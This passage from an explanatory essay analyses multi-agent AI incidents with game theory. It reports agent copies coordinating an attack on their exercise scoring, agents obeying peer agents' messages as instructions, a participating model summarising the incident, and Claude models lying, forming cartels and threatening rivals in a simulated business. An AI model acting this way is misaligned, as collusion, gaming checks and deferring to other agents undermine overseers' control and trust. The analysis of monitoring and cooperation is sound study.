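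Self-interest explains part of this. An agent with an impossible exercise gave up very little, and some of the experiments might have improved its own score if they had worked. But agents also set up automatic reports about the scoring that would reach the others only after their own runs were over, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do.

Even slight concern for the others would have been enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a volunteer gives up a 2 per cent chance of passing its exercise to run an experiment that raises 700 other agents' chances by 0.1 percentage points each. The volunteer loses 0.02 expected passes and the others gain 0.7 in total, so the sacrifice is worthwhile if it gives each of them at least about 3 per cent of the weight it gives itself. The same effect appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma for many players, where larger groups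 need less concern for each other to cooperate.

Concern may be the wrong word, however. METR found that agents joined the attack because they thought the research would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". But the agents may also have taken messages from other agents as instructions. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent played an important role. An agent that follows any confident request has in effect acquired a new principal, rather than made a sacrifice in the game-theoretic sense.

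The evidence has other limits. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the incident, and METR warned that its summaries might be too charitable or exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. The agents did sometimes stop coordinating and come into conflict. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single unreleased OpenAI model, so there is no good comparison with a mixed group.

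### Are copies of one model separate players?

These two cases suggest that a modeller should identify players by their goals, not by the language model they run on. Claude copies with incompatible instructions fought each other, and OpenAI copies with compatible ones worked together. In the vector model, an agent's direction depends heavily on its task, so two copies of the same language model can have quite different directions.

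Copies of a model pose a problem for Nash equilibrium, which is defined by changes in only one player's strategy at a time. If two copies reason alike from the same prompt, whatever leads one to change its strategy may lead the other to change too. The security-dilemma results allow a rough test of this, because all the agents in a game ran on the same model. If each copy of a model had attacked independently at a constant rate, the baseline war rates imply that about 26 of the 80 games would have had a single attacker. The actual number was 25, so the copies appear to have shared a tendency to attack but decided independently whether to do so.

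Anthropic found that agents behaved more alike in longer tasks. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. Similar behaviour does not guarantee cooperation, since copies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer who chooses one policy for two copies of a model should make them cooperate, even though either copy could gain by defecting alone. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies that each defect with probability a get an average of 3 − a − a², which is highest when a is zero. GPT-5's copies attacked about 78 per cent of the time in the baseline security dilemma, but they weren't told that they were facing a copy, so the experiment can't show whether they would have taken the resemblance into account.

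Shared tendencies also mean that a fault in one copy is likely to appear in many others at once. Anderson therefore recommends that developers use a different model, ideally from a different family, to monitor agents. Training agents to get along is only a partial solution, because agents that defer to each other are easier to draw into collusion. Training them to resist manipulation can make them too hostile. In a simulated business competition, Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training against hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of Opus 4.8's training.
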